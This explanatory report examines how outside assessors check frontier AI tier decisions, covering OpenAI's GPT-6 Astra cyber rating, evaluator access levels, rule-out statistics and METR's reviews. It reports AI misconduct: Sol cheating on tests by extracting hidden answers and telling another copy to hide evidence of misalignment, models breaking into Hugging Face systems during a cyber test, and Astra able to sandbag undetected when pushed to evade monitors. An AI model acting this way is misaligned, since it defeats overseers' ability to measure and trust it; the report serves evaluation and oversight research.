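# Third-party AI auditors and notified bodies: what outside assessors may read and check in release evidence

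## What a tier decision is and who checks it from outside

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models available, test each new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. They use the results to decide which risk class, or tier, the model belongs to. This tier decision determines which safeguards the model needs and sometimes whether the developer may release it. Developers make these decisions mostly with their own tests and under rules they wrote themselves. Outside assessors, who are people or bodies not employed by the developer, examine the evidence behind a tier decision and judge whether it supports the decision.

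Most assessors of frontier models work by agreement with the developer. The European Union also has notified bodies, organisations that a member state designates to carry out checks under EU product law. They certify certain high-risk AI systems, including some biometric systems, but do not approve general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT.

### How a framework gates a release

A developer sets out its rules for tier decisions in its safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous-capability thresholds to required safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It looks for ways these could lead to "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

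Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI commits to having adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and the safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model.

A release therefore depends on the claims that the model belongs in a given tier and that the safeguards are good enough for that tier. Inside OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group advises on the safeguards, the top leadership approves or rejects its recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. By November 2026 the company had added safety reviews at earlier points too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one that a model must pass before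 it moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers.

### The Astra decision

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if it can, without human help, find zero-day flaws (ones unknown to the software's makers) of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits for them. It also does so if it can devise and carry out novel end-to-end attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

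The decision took about four weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached the night before. That was enough for OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the firm designation on 1 September, and the release followed two days later.

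The evidence included Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI distrusted that score. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw and used that one. OpenAI then built a second version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

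OpenAI's security staff also tested Astra on real software in a lab. They could supervise for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox after 29 hours, though the staff later determined that this browser build lacked some production defences. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official stable release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

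Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, ran its own trials. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's main suite, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-day flaws in browsers and phones. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

These results may be compatible. OpenAI gave Astra up to 64 sub-agents and many hours per target, and Irregular may have worked with different limits or a stricter definition of "fully hardened". An outside reader can't tell, partly because OpenAI withheld the product names while the flaws may remain unpatched. The published list of one browser and one operating system is also fairly short, given that the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems. If OpenAI chose the wrong tier, it erred on the side of caution.

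The claim about safeguards is harder to assess. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The company paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It linked the pause to a July incident in which other OpenAI models, during a cyber test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls and restarted a large training run on 28 August. Meanwhile, it was rewriting the framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

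In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says the safeguards must cover malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model, but it gives no pass mark for either. OpenAI may well have written a proper Critical standard before it went ahead, but an outsider would need to see its internal documents to know.

The decision's most visible effect was to limit who gets the strongest cyber tools. OpenAI first opened advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with wider access to follow through Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted defenders. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit without Daybreak Blue and 92% with it. Everyone else got a more restricted model. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that OpenAI warned the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including some unrelated to security.

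### What a release file contains

Tier-decision documents record a decision like this one. The release evidence consists of these documents and the test results, logs, data and safeguard checks behind them. A complete file would hold the following items, and the Astra release is a fair guide to how much of each the public gets.

- The threshold definition. The general wording is public. Each test also needs its own cut-off, and OpenAI prints many of these, such as a score of 0.60 on a protein-prediction test, a figure it chose after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. For a test of debugging research code, the card's text gives Astra's score (78.05%) and places it below the cut-off for High, without stating the cut-off.
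- The test protocol, which covers the tasks, the model version, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring rules. Readers of a system card get an outline, usually too thin for anyone to repeat the test.
- Raw results and transcripts, meaning the full record of what the model wrote and did in each attempt. The public sees averages and a few excerpts.
- The elicitation record. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability, through prompting, tools or further training. OpenAI concedes that its results are a lower bound on what Astra can do. How far below the true ceiling they lie depends on how hard the testers tried, and the card describes that effort only in part.
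- Staff surveys. These matter most for self-improvement, where OpenAI's High threshold compares a model's impact to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Asking the researchers is one natural way to find out. The self-improvement section of the Astra card has five technical evaluations and no staff survey.
- Safeguard tests. OpenAI published a good deal here, including that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat a model's refusals), against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The published text is a summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which has further details that could help attackers.
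- Internal review and dissent. The public learns that the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on Astra's safeguards. The card does not include the recommendation itself or say whether any member disagreed.
- The sign-off, with whatever conditions came attached. For Astra the public has a statement that OpenAI's leadership found the safeguards sufficient for launch.

The public normally sees the thresholds, the headline scores and a selection of safeguard results, but very little of the argument in between. Many readers will see even less, because the card's own summary, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), reduces the whole launch to seven points.

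### Who the assessors are

Four kinds of assessor may see more of the file than the public does. They differ in who appoints them and what they can do about a bad answer.

| Assessor | Who appoints it | What it examines | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract evaluator, such as Irregular | The developer, by agreement | Capabilities and safeguards, sometimes the written risk case | No, unless the developer has agreed to be bound |
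| Government institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute | A government; the developer usually grants access voluntarily | Capabilities and safeguards, often in security-sensitive fields | Not by its own finding |
| Statutory auditor | Usually the developer, because a law calls for an audit | Compliance with the law or with the developer's own framework | Not directly, though a regulator may act on the report |
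| Notified body | A member state designates it; the system's maker hires it | Quality management and technical documents of certain high-risk systems | Yes, where the system needs its certificate for the EU market |

The notified body is the only one of the four with a veto, and its veto does not cover general-purpose models. For a model like Astra, an assessor's influence depends on what it finds, whom it can tell and how much time it has. OpenAI reports that the UK institute could not complete the part of its planned testing in which Astra acts over many steps, and that limited testing time reduced the depth of its analysis.

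### Three functions of outside assessment

"Outside assessment" covers several kinds of work, some of which barely check the developer. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, distinguishes three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means that the assessor examines the developer's own work. The assessor may rerun selected tests, ideally those with results close to a threshold, which requires a near-identical model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. In a methodology review, the assessor judges whether a test measures the right thing, for instance whether a quiz on pathogens indicates anything about the ability to make a weapon. Because the assessor works from design documents, this review cannot catch mistakes in how the developer ran the test. In a holistic review, the assessor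 follows the whole argument from the evidence to the decision. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has reviewed developers' risk reports in roughly this way. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the documents used in a holistic review describe how safeguards should work, which may not match what is running.

To check robustness, the assessor uses different methods from the developer's and sees whether the developer's conclusion still holds. Irregular's trials of Astra are an example, as is the work of the four private companies that OpenAI hired to attack Astra's safeguards.

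Supplementation means lending the developer skills or staff it lacks. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific, for example, helped OpenAI build a 60-question test of hands-on biological knowledge. Such help improves the developer's own test but doesn't provide a second opinion on the result. A system card can therefore name many outside partners and still contain little independent checking. In the Astra card's chapter on tier decisions, OpenAI describes no outside review of its written argument for the Critical cyber rating.

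The Forum's report is the industry's account of its own practice, and it leaves the timing and depth of any assessment to the developer. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and a large group of co-authors want considerably more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rigorous checks of developers' claims and practices, based on deep, secure access to non-public information.

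### Why a published summary is not enough

Brundage and colleagues argue that public documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test, show whether its conclusions generalise, or reveal whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. The Astra card illustrates the problem, even though it is long and often candid.

Astra scored 63.33% on the Gryphon test, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. But Astra refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, a difference of 16 questions out of 60. Counting refusals this way is the cautious choice, and OpenAI put Astra at High for biology, but a reader has to trust the company's method for spotting refusals. An assessor with the transcripts could read the answers and count the refusals again.

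Another biology test asked models to pick the one protein in a group of five that would bind to a target. The models weren't supposed to know that there was only one. OpenAI's staff read the transcripts and found that some interim versions had worked this out from a label in the test environment containing "single_true". Staff could not have learned this from the scores alone. The problem was one reason OpenAI retired the test.

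OpenAI also added some of the caveats late. On 9 September, six days after the release, it expanded the card's discussion of its alignment tests, which look for unauthorised behaviour by the model, and added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. On 22 September it corrected several health-test scores because it had misconfigured the original runs.

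There are good reasons to keep much of this material private. Transcripts of successful attacks on unpatched software would help criminals, and a full description of the safeguards would help people get around them. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, and compare the solution to financial auditing, where an independent expert reads the private records and publishes a conclusion. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the problems described above voluntarily, but through voluntary disclosure the public learns only about the problems OpenAI found and chose to publish.

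## Access to the model: what outside tests can and cannot establish

An evaluator can go beyond the published summary and test the model directly. What the test can show depends on which version of the model the developer provides, what technical information comes with it, and how much time the evaluator has. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 review, finds little consensus on protocols for outside evaluation and calls the depth of access a central difficulty.

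### Three access levels

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed a shared vocabulary for describing evaluators' access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the model's responses. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, or some control over them. White-box access gives full access to the internals. The paper combines these types of access with information and time into three levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level before it.

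| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, a version without refusals, raw chain of thought, safety filters on or off | Further training on the evaluator's own data, the probability of each output word, the filters' responses | Full view of internal activity and the ability to change it, direct access to the filters |
| Information | System prompt and tools, dual-use topics in the training data, the developer's assertions about its own tests, how the filters work | Detailed test methods, settings used when the model runs | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
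| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates, or models with low systemic risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or a release that hinges on the result |
| EU Code's standard | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row concerns the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it in practical terms. The Code names three standards that could count as appropriate, and Charnock and colleagues match one access level to each. The matching is their own interpretation, based on what companies have made public. They also warn that following best practice doesn't guarantee compliance.

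On their reading, AL1 is the minimum the Code allows, and developers have given evaluators less time than it requires. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator can run public benchmarks and try some obvious attacks in a few days, but designing a new test, building tools for the model to use or rerunning a test that broke usually takes longer. During a long window, however, the developer may keep changing the model and then ship a version the evaluator didn't test.

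Technical information mostly helps an evaluator interpret a result. If a model won't answer a question about pathogens, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may show that the developer told it not to. In other cases, the information may be little more than a yes or no. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which gave METR some context but nothing it could check.

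### What each form of access can test

The ordinary interface, with every safeguard running, is the right place to test whether the safeguards work, because testing the model alone would not reveal flaws in the filters around it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the UK institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem, and that its own external red-teaming (testing by people who attack the system) confirmed that the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks.

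The same interface is poorly suited to measuring ability because refusals and filters hide it. For a rule-out, a finding that a model hasn't reached a capability threshold, the evaluator needs a version without refusals. Otherwise, the evaluator can't tell whether the model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. This ambiguity accounted for the change in Astra's biology score from 63% to 90%. The evaluator still has to trust that the version without refusals is otherwise the same model.

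Raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, helps evaluators check whether a test score reflects the model's ability. It can show that a model failed on purpose, or passed by exploiting a bug. Without it, an evaluator may miss either problem.

A model's written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. These adversarial tests show what Astra can do under instruction, but not that it does this unprompted. OpenAI saw no sign of reasoning concealed inside ordinary text.

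Astra can also do a fair amount without writing any reasoning. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's time horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra came close to the test suite's upper limit. If the estimate is about right, someone reading the chain of thought could miss planning that would take a person half an hour.

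Fine-tuning a model (training it further on the evaluator's own examples) tests whether a dangerous ability is absent or only suppressed. A developer can train a model to avoid a subject while much of the underlying knowledge remains. An evaluator who can only write prompts may never elicit that knowledge, and may report that the model is less capable than it is. This matters most when customers can fine-tune the model, since they could undo the suppression after release.

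The deepest access is to a model's weights (the numbers set by training) and activations (the values it computes as it handles a prompt). Assessors can use both to help test the claim that a model has no hidden behaviour, such as a backdoor, in which a secret trigger makes the model act differently. *AI Integrity* (2026) notes that white-box methods, which use this access, can often detect backdoors that black-box testing misses. But most of the evidence comes from open models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

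In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure how much seeing inside a model helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to tell dishonest responses from honest ones. They then varied how much of the audited model a probe could see, how many queries it had and how large the probe was. A probe's score is the chance that it rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

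In one experiment, a developer cheated its auditor by reporting the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor asked about. A probe with access only to the model's final prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power it had. Access to the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average, and access to the internal layers added roughly another 0.11. The audited models were 1,500 small classifiers, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a frontier system. But the prediction-only probe failed because the developer picked false answers that looked plausible from outside, and that problem probably will carry over.

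Goyal and colleagues also tested lie detection on four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access scored 0.90. It scored 0.92 with access to one internal layer and only 100 transcripts, and 0.98 with that layer and 3,000 transcripts. Deeper layers added little, except on the Mistral model.

The probes were trained on models that had been instructed to lie. On other kinds of lie, such as a model falsely denying that it knows something, the average score with full access and the most training data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Extra training data often lowered scores on these other lies, plausibly because the probes learned quirks of the lies in their training data. A real evaluator doesn't know in advance what kind of lie to train for, so 0.67 may be the more realistic figure.

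### What sixty failures prove

Even with the right version of the model, a rule-out runs into simple statistics. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 60 independent attempts at building a working exploit, and it fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

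(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. With 60 failures the bound is about 5%, so the results are still compatible with a model that succeeds once in 20 attempts. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

Bringing the bound down to 1% takes about 300 failed runs, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. Quiz questions can be run that many times quickly, but the kind of task that decides a cyber rating takes much longer. Astra needed 29 hours for its browser escape, and 300 runs of that length would take 8,700 hours. An evaluator could run many of them in parallel, but probably not in a one-week window with ordinary rate limits.

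The calculation also assumes that the attempts measure what the model can do. If the evaluator used a poor prompt, gave the model the wrong tools or cut it off early, the 5% bound applies only under those same conditions. A criminal group with better tools may get a very different success rate. More attempts with the same weak setup won't reveal this, because they only give a more precise estimate of how the model performs with that setup. The EU Code therefore expects developers to match the abilities of likely misusers when they draw out a model's capabilities, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes.

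A model that recognises when it is being tested can make the upper bound on its success rate meaningless. If it recognises 48 of the 60 attempts as tests and fails those on purpose, only the other 12 give any information about its ability, and the bound rises from 5% to about 22%. If it recognises all 60, the evaluator learns nothing about what it would do elsewhere. The evaluator usually can't tell how many attempts the model recognised.

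According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, Apollo Research found that Astra recognised in its reasoning, substantially more often than Sol did, that it was being evaluated. A model can recognise a test without deliberately underperforming on it, and Apollo also recorded a much lower rate of data falsification for Astra than for Sol. But that lower rate is harder to interpret if Astra knew it was being tested.

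### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can also spoil a measurement by cheating its way to a pass. This happened in June 2026, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided:

- API access to the final version of Sol and to a "railfree" version, without the usual guardrails
- API access to its raw chain of thought
- a guide for outside assessors on setting up the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
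- updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report

OpenAI also shared other benchmark scores and information about internal incidents. Under the January taxonomy, the model access still counts as black-box, although it is far more than a customer gets.

METR tried to estimate Sol's time horizon on its suite of software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

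The time horizon then depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None stated |

All three ways of scoring the cheating attempts have problems. A model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the work honestly, so counting cheating as failure may understate its ability. Counting it as success gives credit for a different skill and produces a figure well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative, so the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

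METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it produced a usable estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. For Sol, the choice of scoring rule alone changes the result by a factor of about 24. METR believes the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often a model cheats, so another team might well have got a different result.

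METR still said, in a post that OpenAI had to approve before publication, that it did not believe Sol met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This judgement is reasonable and may well be right. But it relies partly on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and partly on the assumption that Sol is close to the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and an independent measurement is supposed to check that assumption.

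More access would probably not have fixed METR's measurement of Sol. METR had the version without guardrails and could read the model's reasoning. It didn't have enough long tasks that Sol couldn't cheat on, and access to the weights would not have provided them. A developer can therefore grant everything an evaluator asks for and still not get a number that supports its tier decision.

METR found the cheating somewhat reassuring because Sol misbehaved fairly openly and OpenAI's monitoring caught relevant incidents, which suggests that the monitoring would also catch something worse. The incidents OpenAI reported included attempts by Sol to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, since that model might have learned to hide them.

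METR says a traditional pre-release evaluation can't establish whether a model has improved or just become better at evading monitors, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Most outside evaluators still lack this access. They typically test a version of the model through an API, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes, so they don't see how the model interacts with the systems where the developer trains and uses it.

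### The security objection

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. Someone who can see the probability of each output word may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design. A dishonest evaluator could plan a cyberattack using a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Evaluators who work for several companies might carry know-how from one to another, even if they are honest. A shared model can also leak. In 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

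Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) wrote *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with Google's support and advice from 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers. The report's Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access would help with each kind of harm. A "high" rating means that the harm would be significantly harder to bring about without that access.

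| Kind of access | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Jailbreaks | Model theft, weaponisation, stolen credentials, lingering access | Reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Reading the internals | Model theft, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreaks, weaponisation, stolen credentials | None |
| Changing the internals | Manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponisation, lingering access | Model theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials | None |
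| Configuration | None | Jailbreaks, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, lingering access | Manipulation |
| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure | Manipulation, weaponisation, stolen credentials | Jailbreaks |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreaks, stolen credentials | Manipulation, weaponisation |
| Tools and environment | Lingering access | Jailbreaks | None |
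| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, lingering access | Model theft, manipulation, weaponisation, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreaks |

"Reconstruction" here means learning enough about how a developer built a model to make a similar one. "Lingering access" means an evaluator's login still works after the job is over. Where a risk doesn't appear in a row, the matrix marks it as not applicable.

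Hurel and colleagues conclude that changing a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access, and that querying the model and seeing evaluation results are the least risky overall. The second conclusion is a little odd, since configuration is the only row in their matrix without a high rating. They describe the ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical. The matrix rates what each type of access makes possible, not how likely a vetted evaluator is to abuse it.

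Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues place raw chain of thought at AL1, but another paper that borrows the AL1 to AL3 labels places it at AL2. An agreement that promises "AL1 access" could therefore leave out the raw chain of thought, which an evaluator needs to spot a model deliberately failing a test. Until the definitions settle, evaluators are better off naming each item they want.

The sharper disagreement is over fine-tuning. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues include it in AL2, which they consider within developers' reach today and unlikely to pose significant security risks. In the RUSI matrix, it counts as changing the internals, the row with the most high ratings. The two views are easier to reconcile if the evaluator trains a separate copy that stays on the developer's servers. Changes to that copy can't affect the product customers use, and the developer can delete the copy afterwards.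 It could still help someone plan an attack while it exists, so the developer would want to log the sessions and vet the people using it. Hurel and colleagues recommend both precautions, along with sandboxed fine-tuning and logins that expire automatically.

Letting an evaluator read a model's internals may be easier to arrange than the matrix suggests. The matrix rates the risk of theft as high on the assumption that someone could copy the weights, but an evaluator can run many white-box tools through an interface while the weights stay with the developer. The lie-detection experiments suggest starting with the single layer closest to the output.

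## Reading the developer's written case

An evaluator can also check a tier decision by reading the developer's argument for it, without running the model. Such reviews matter more as models improve. Once a model passes nearly every test of an ability, the developer can no longer use those tests to show that the model falls short of a threshold, and has to rely on other evidence, such as the opinions of its own staff.

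By February 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was publishing risk reports that argue how much danger its models pose. METR has reviewed several of them by splitting the argument into separate claims and grading each one.

### How METR reviews a risk report

METR starts by identifying the claims that the conclusion depends on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) did not mark which claims were essential to its section on automated research, so METR chose five itself, paraphrasing some and combining several sentences to form others. Identifying these claims matters because a reviewer who grades only the conclusion can miss a weak step in the argument for it.

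The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) was easier for reviewers to start on because its chapter on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer didn't intend) consists of eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic hasn't noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests. Two of these pieces of evidence establish only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". A reviewer can check each piece and then ask whether together they justify the stronger claim. They may not if they share a weakness, such as a reliance on tests that a model could recognise.

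METR then asks for the evidence the developer didn't publish. For METR's review of the February section, Anthropic supplied a document with an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, and the questions from a staff survey. A small METR team could discuss the material with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. The team also had papers from an earlier review, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

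METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, grades each claim on three dimensions:

- Adequacy of information: does the developer explain its evidence clearly, or does it leave ambiguities that it could easily clear up by sharing more?
- Analytical rigour: does the reasoning support the claim, and is the developer realistic about the strength of its evidence?
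- Agreement: does METR believe the claim, given the evidence in the report or from anywhere else?

METR also lists its objections and grades how serious each one is. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue introduces real uncertainty about a claim or part of it, but METR doesn't think it affects the key conclusion. A critical issue is likely to affect that conclusion. METR grades a claim "sufficient" if it has no issues or only minor ones.

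The developer sees the criticism before the public does. METR began the official review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April, and published on 8 May. These exchanges let the developer correct misunderstandings, but they also give it time to fix its report before the criticism is published, so the criticism may no longer match the text.

METR wrote two reviews of Anthropic's report. The original covers the report as Anthropic first presented it, and the updated one accounts for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. An appendix to the updated review lists the objections METR removed and why. METR recommends the original, which is sensible because it assesses the argument Anthropic actually relied on.

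### The survey behind the February rule-out

The section METR reviewed in May concerns the risk that a model automates research and development in a field where rapid progress could be catastrophic. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models. The company focused on AI research, the field it understands best, and treated automation there as an early sign of automation elsewhere. It reasoned that if Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, it couldn't fully automate AI research, and other dangerous fields would also be safe from automation for now.

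Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the claim that it couldn't replace a junior researcher rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (an "L4") within three months. Respondents were to assume modest improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding, the software that runs a model as an agent. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

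Eleven of the 16 chose that answer at first. Anthropic contacted the other five by direct message. According to the company, they either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then wrote in its report that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the response as a no. That explanation may well be true, but an answer to a different question is not evidence either way about whether the model meets the threshold. METR suggested writing instead that one participant did not directly answer and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up.

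The lowest answer is a bigger problem than the missing one. If all 16 employees had believed there was a 30% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher within three months, they would all have ticked the lowest answer, and the survey would have shown unanimous agreement that the model was below the threshold. A 30% chance is far too high to support a claim that the risk is very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people enter any percentage.

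Even with better answer options, employees might not answer accurately. METR has run randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity, and that experience made it doubt that people give well-calibrated answers about AI's effect on their own work. It was especially sceptical that employees could predict how much more a model they had not used much could do with better elicitation.

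The follow-up could have biased the result even if every conversation was fair, because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied a higher risk. An employee who had misread the threshold as harder to meet than it was, and so answered "unlikely", got no message. Correcting mistakes in only one direction pushes the total towards a rule-out. METR was more concerned that people might feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation. It called this a minor issue and had no reason to think the messages put strong pressure on anyone, but Anthropic had given it only summaries of the messages.

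The questionnaire's purpose was also obvious. Its title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 is one of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels), and its opening line described it as one of the company's main inputs on ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR didn't object to telling employees the survey's purpose, but thought the wording might have nudged them towards understating what the model could do.

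METR also considered 16 responses too few to be strong evidence. If 16 people picked at random from a large staff all gave the same answer, up to about 17% of the whole staff could still disagree, at 95% confidence, according to the formula for failed test attempts. Anthropic's respondents weren't unanimous until the company followed up.

### Which problems only the private papers revealed

METR's two reviews together contain nine objections. An outsider could have raised some from the published documents, including the Opus 4.6 system card, where Anthropic disclosed the five initial answers and the follow-up. Raising the others required access to the questionnaire or Anthropic's letters to METR.

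| Problem | METR's grade | Where the problem shows |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer covers every probability under 50% | Significant | Questionnaire |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | Significant | Correspondence |
| The title and wording point towards a rule-out | Minor | Questionnaire |
| The survey assumed "modest" scaffolding improvements, but Anthropic left out "modest" in its report | Minor | Questionnaire, read against the report |
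| Anthropic followed up on the higher-risk answers | Minor | System card |
| The survey had only 16 responses | Minor | Published account of the survey |
| Employees may judge AI's effect on their work poorly | Significant | Published account, with METR's own research |
| Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research is an early sign for other fields | Significant | Risk report |
| AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it | Significant | Risk report |

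METR removed its objections to the missing answer and the word "modest" from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct both. It then had no other objection to how Anthropic presented its evidence. The corrections did not fix the survey itself, whose results still couldn't distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance.

Anthropic's omission of the word "modest" is small, but it changes what the employees were predicting. Someone who thought a model could replace a junior researcher after a major rebuild of its tools could still answer no to the survey's question. The omission made the result look slightly stronger than it was, and nobody could have noticed it without comparing the questionnaire with the report.

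Anthropic privately sent METR an analysis of how its staff used Opus 4.6, results on a capability index and examples of the model's mistakes. METR said these were meaningful further evidence that the risk was low, though not enough to show that it was very low. It also found that Anthropic's published summaries were generally consistent with what the company had told it in private.

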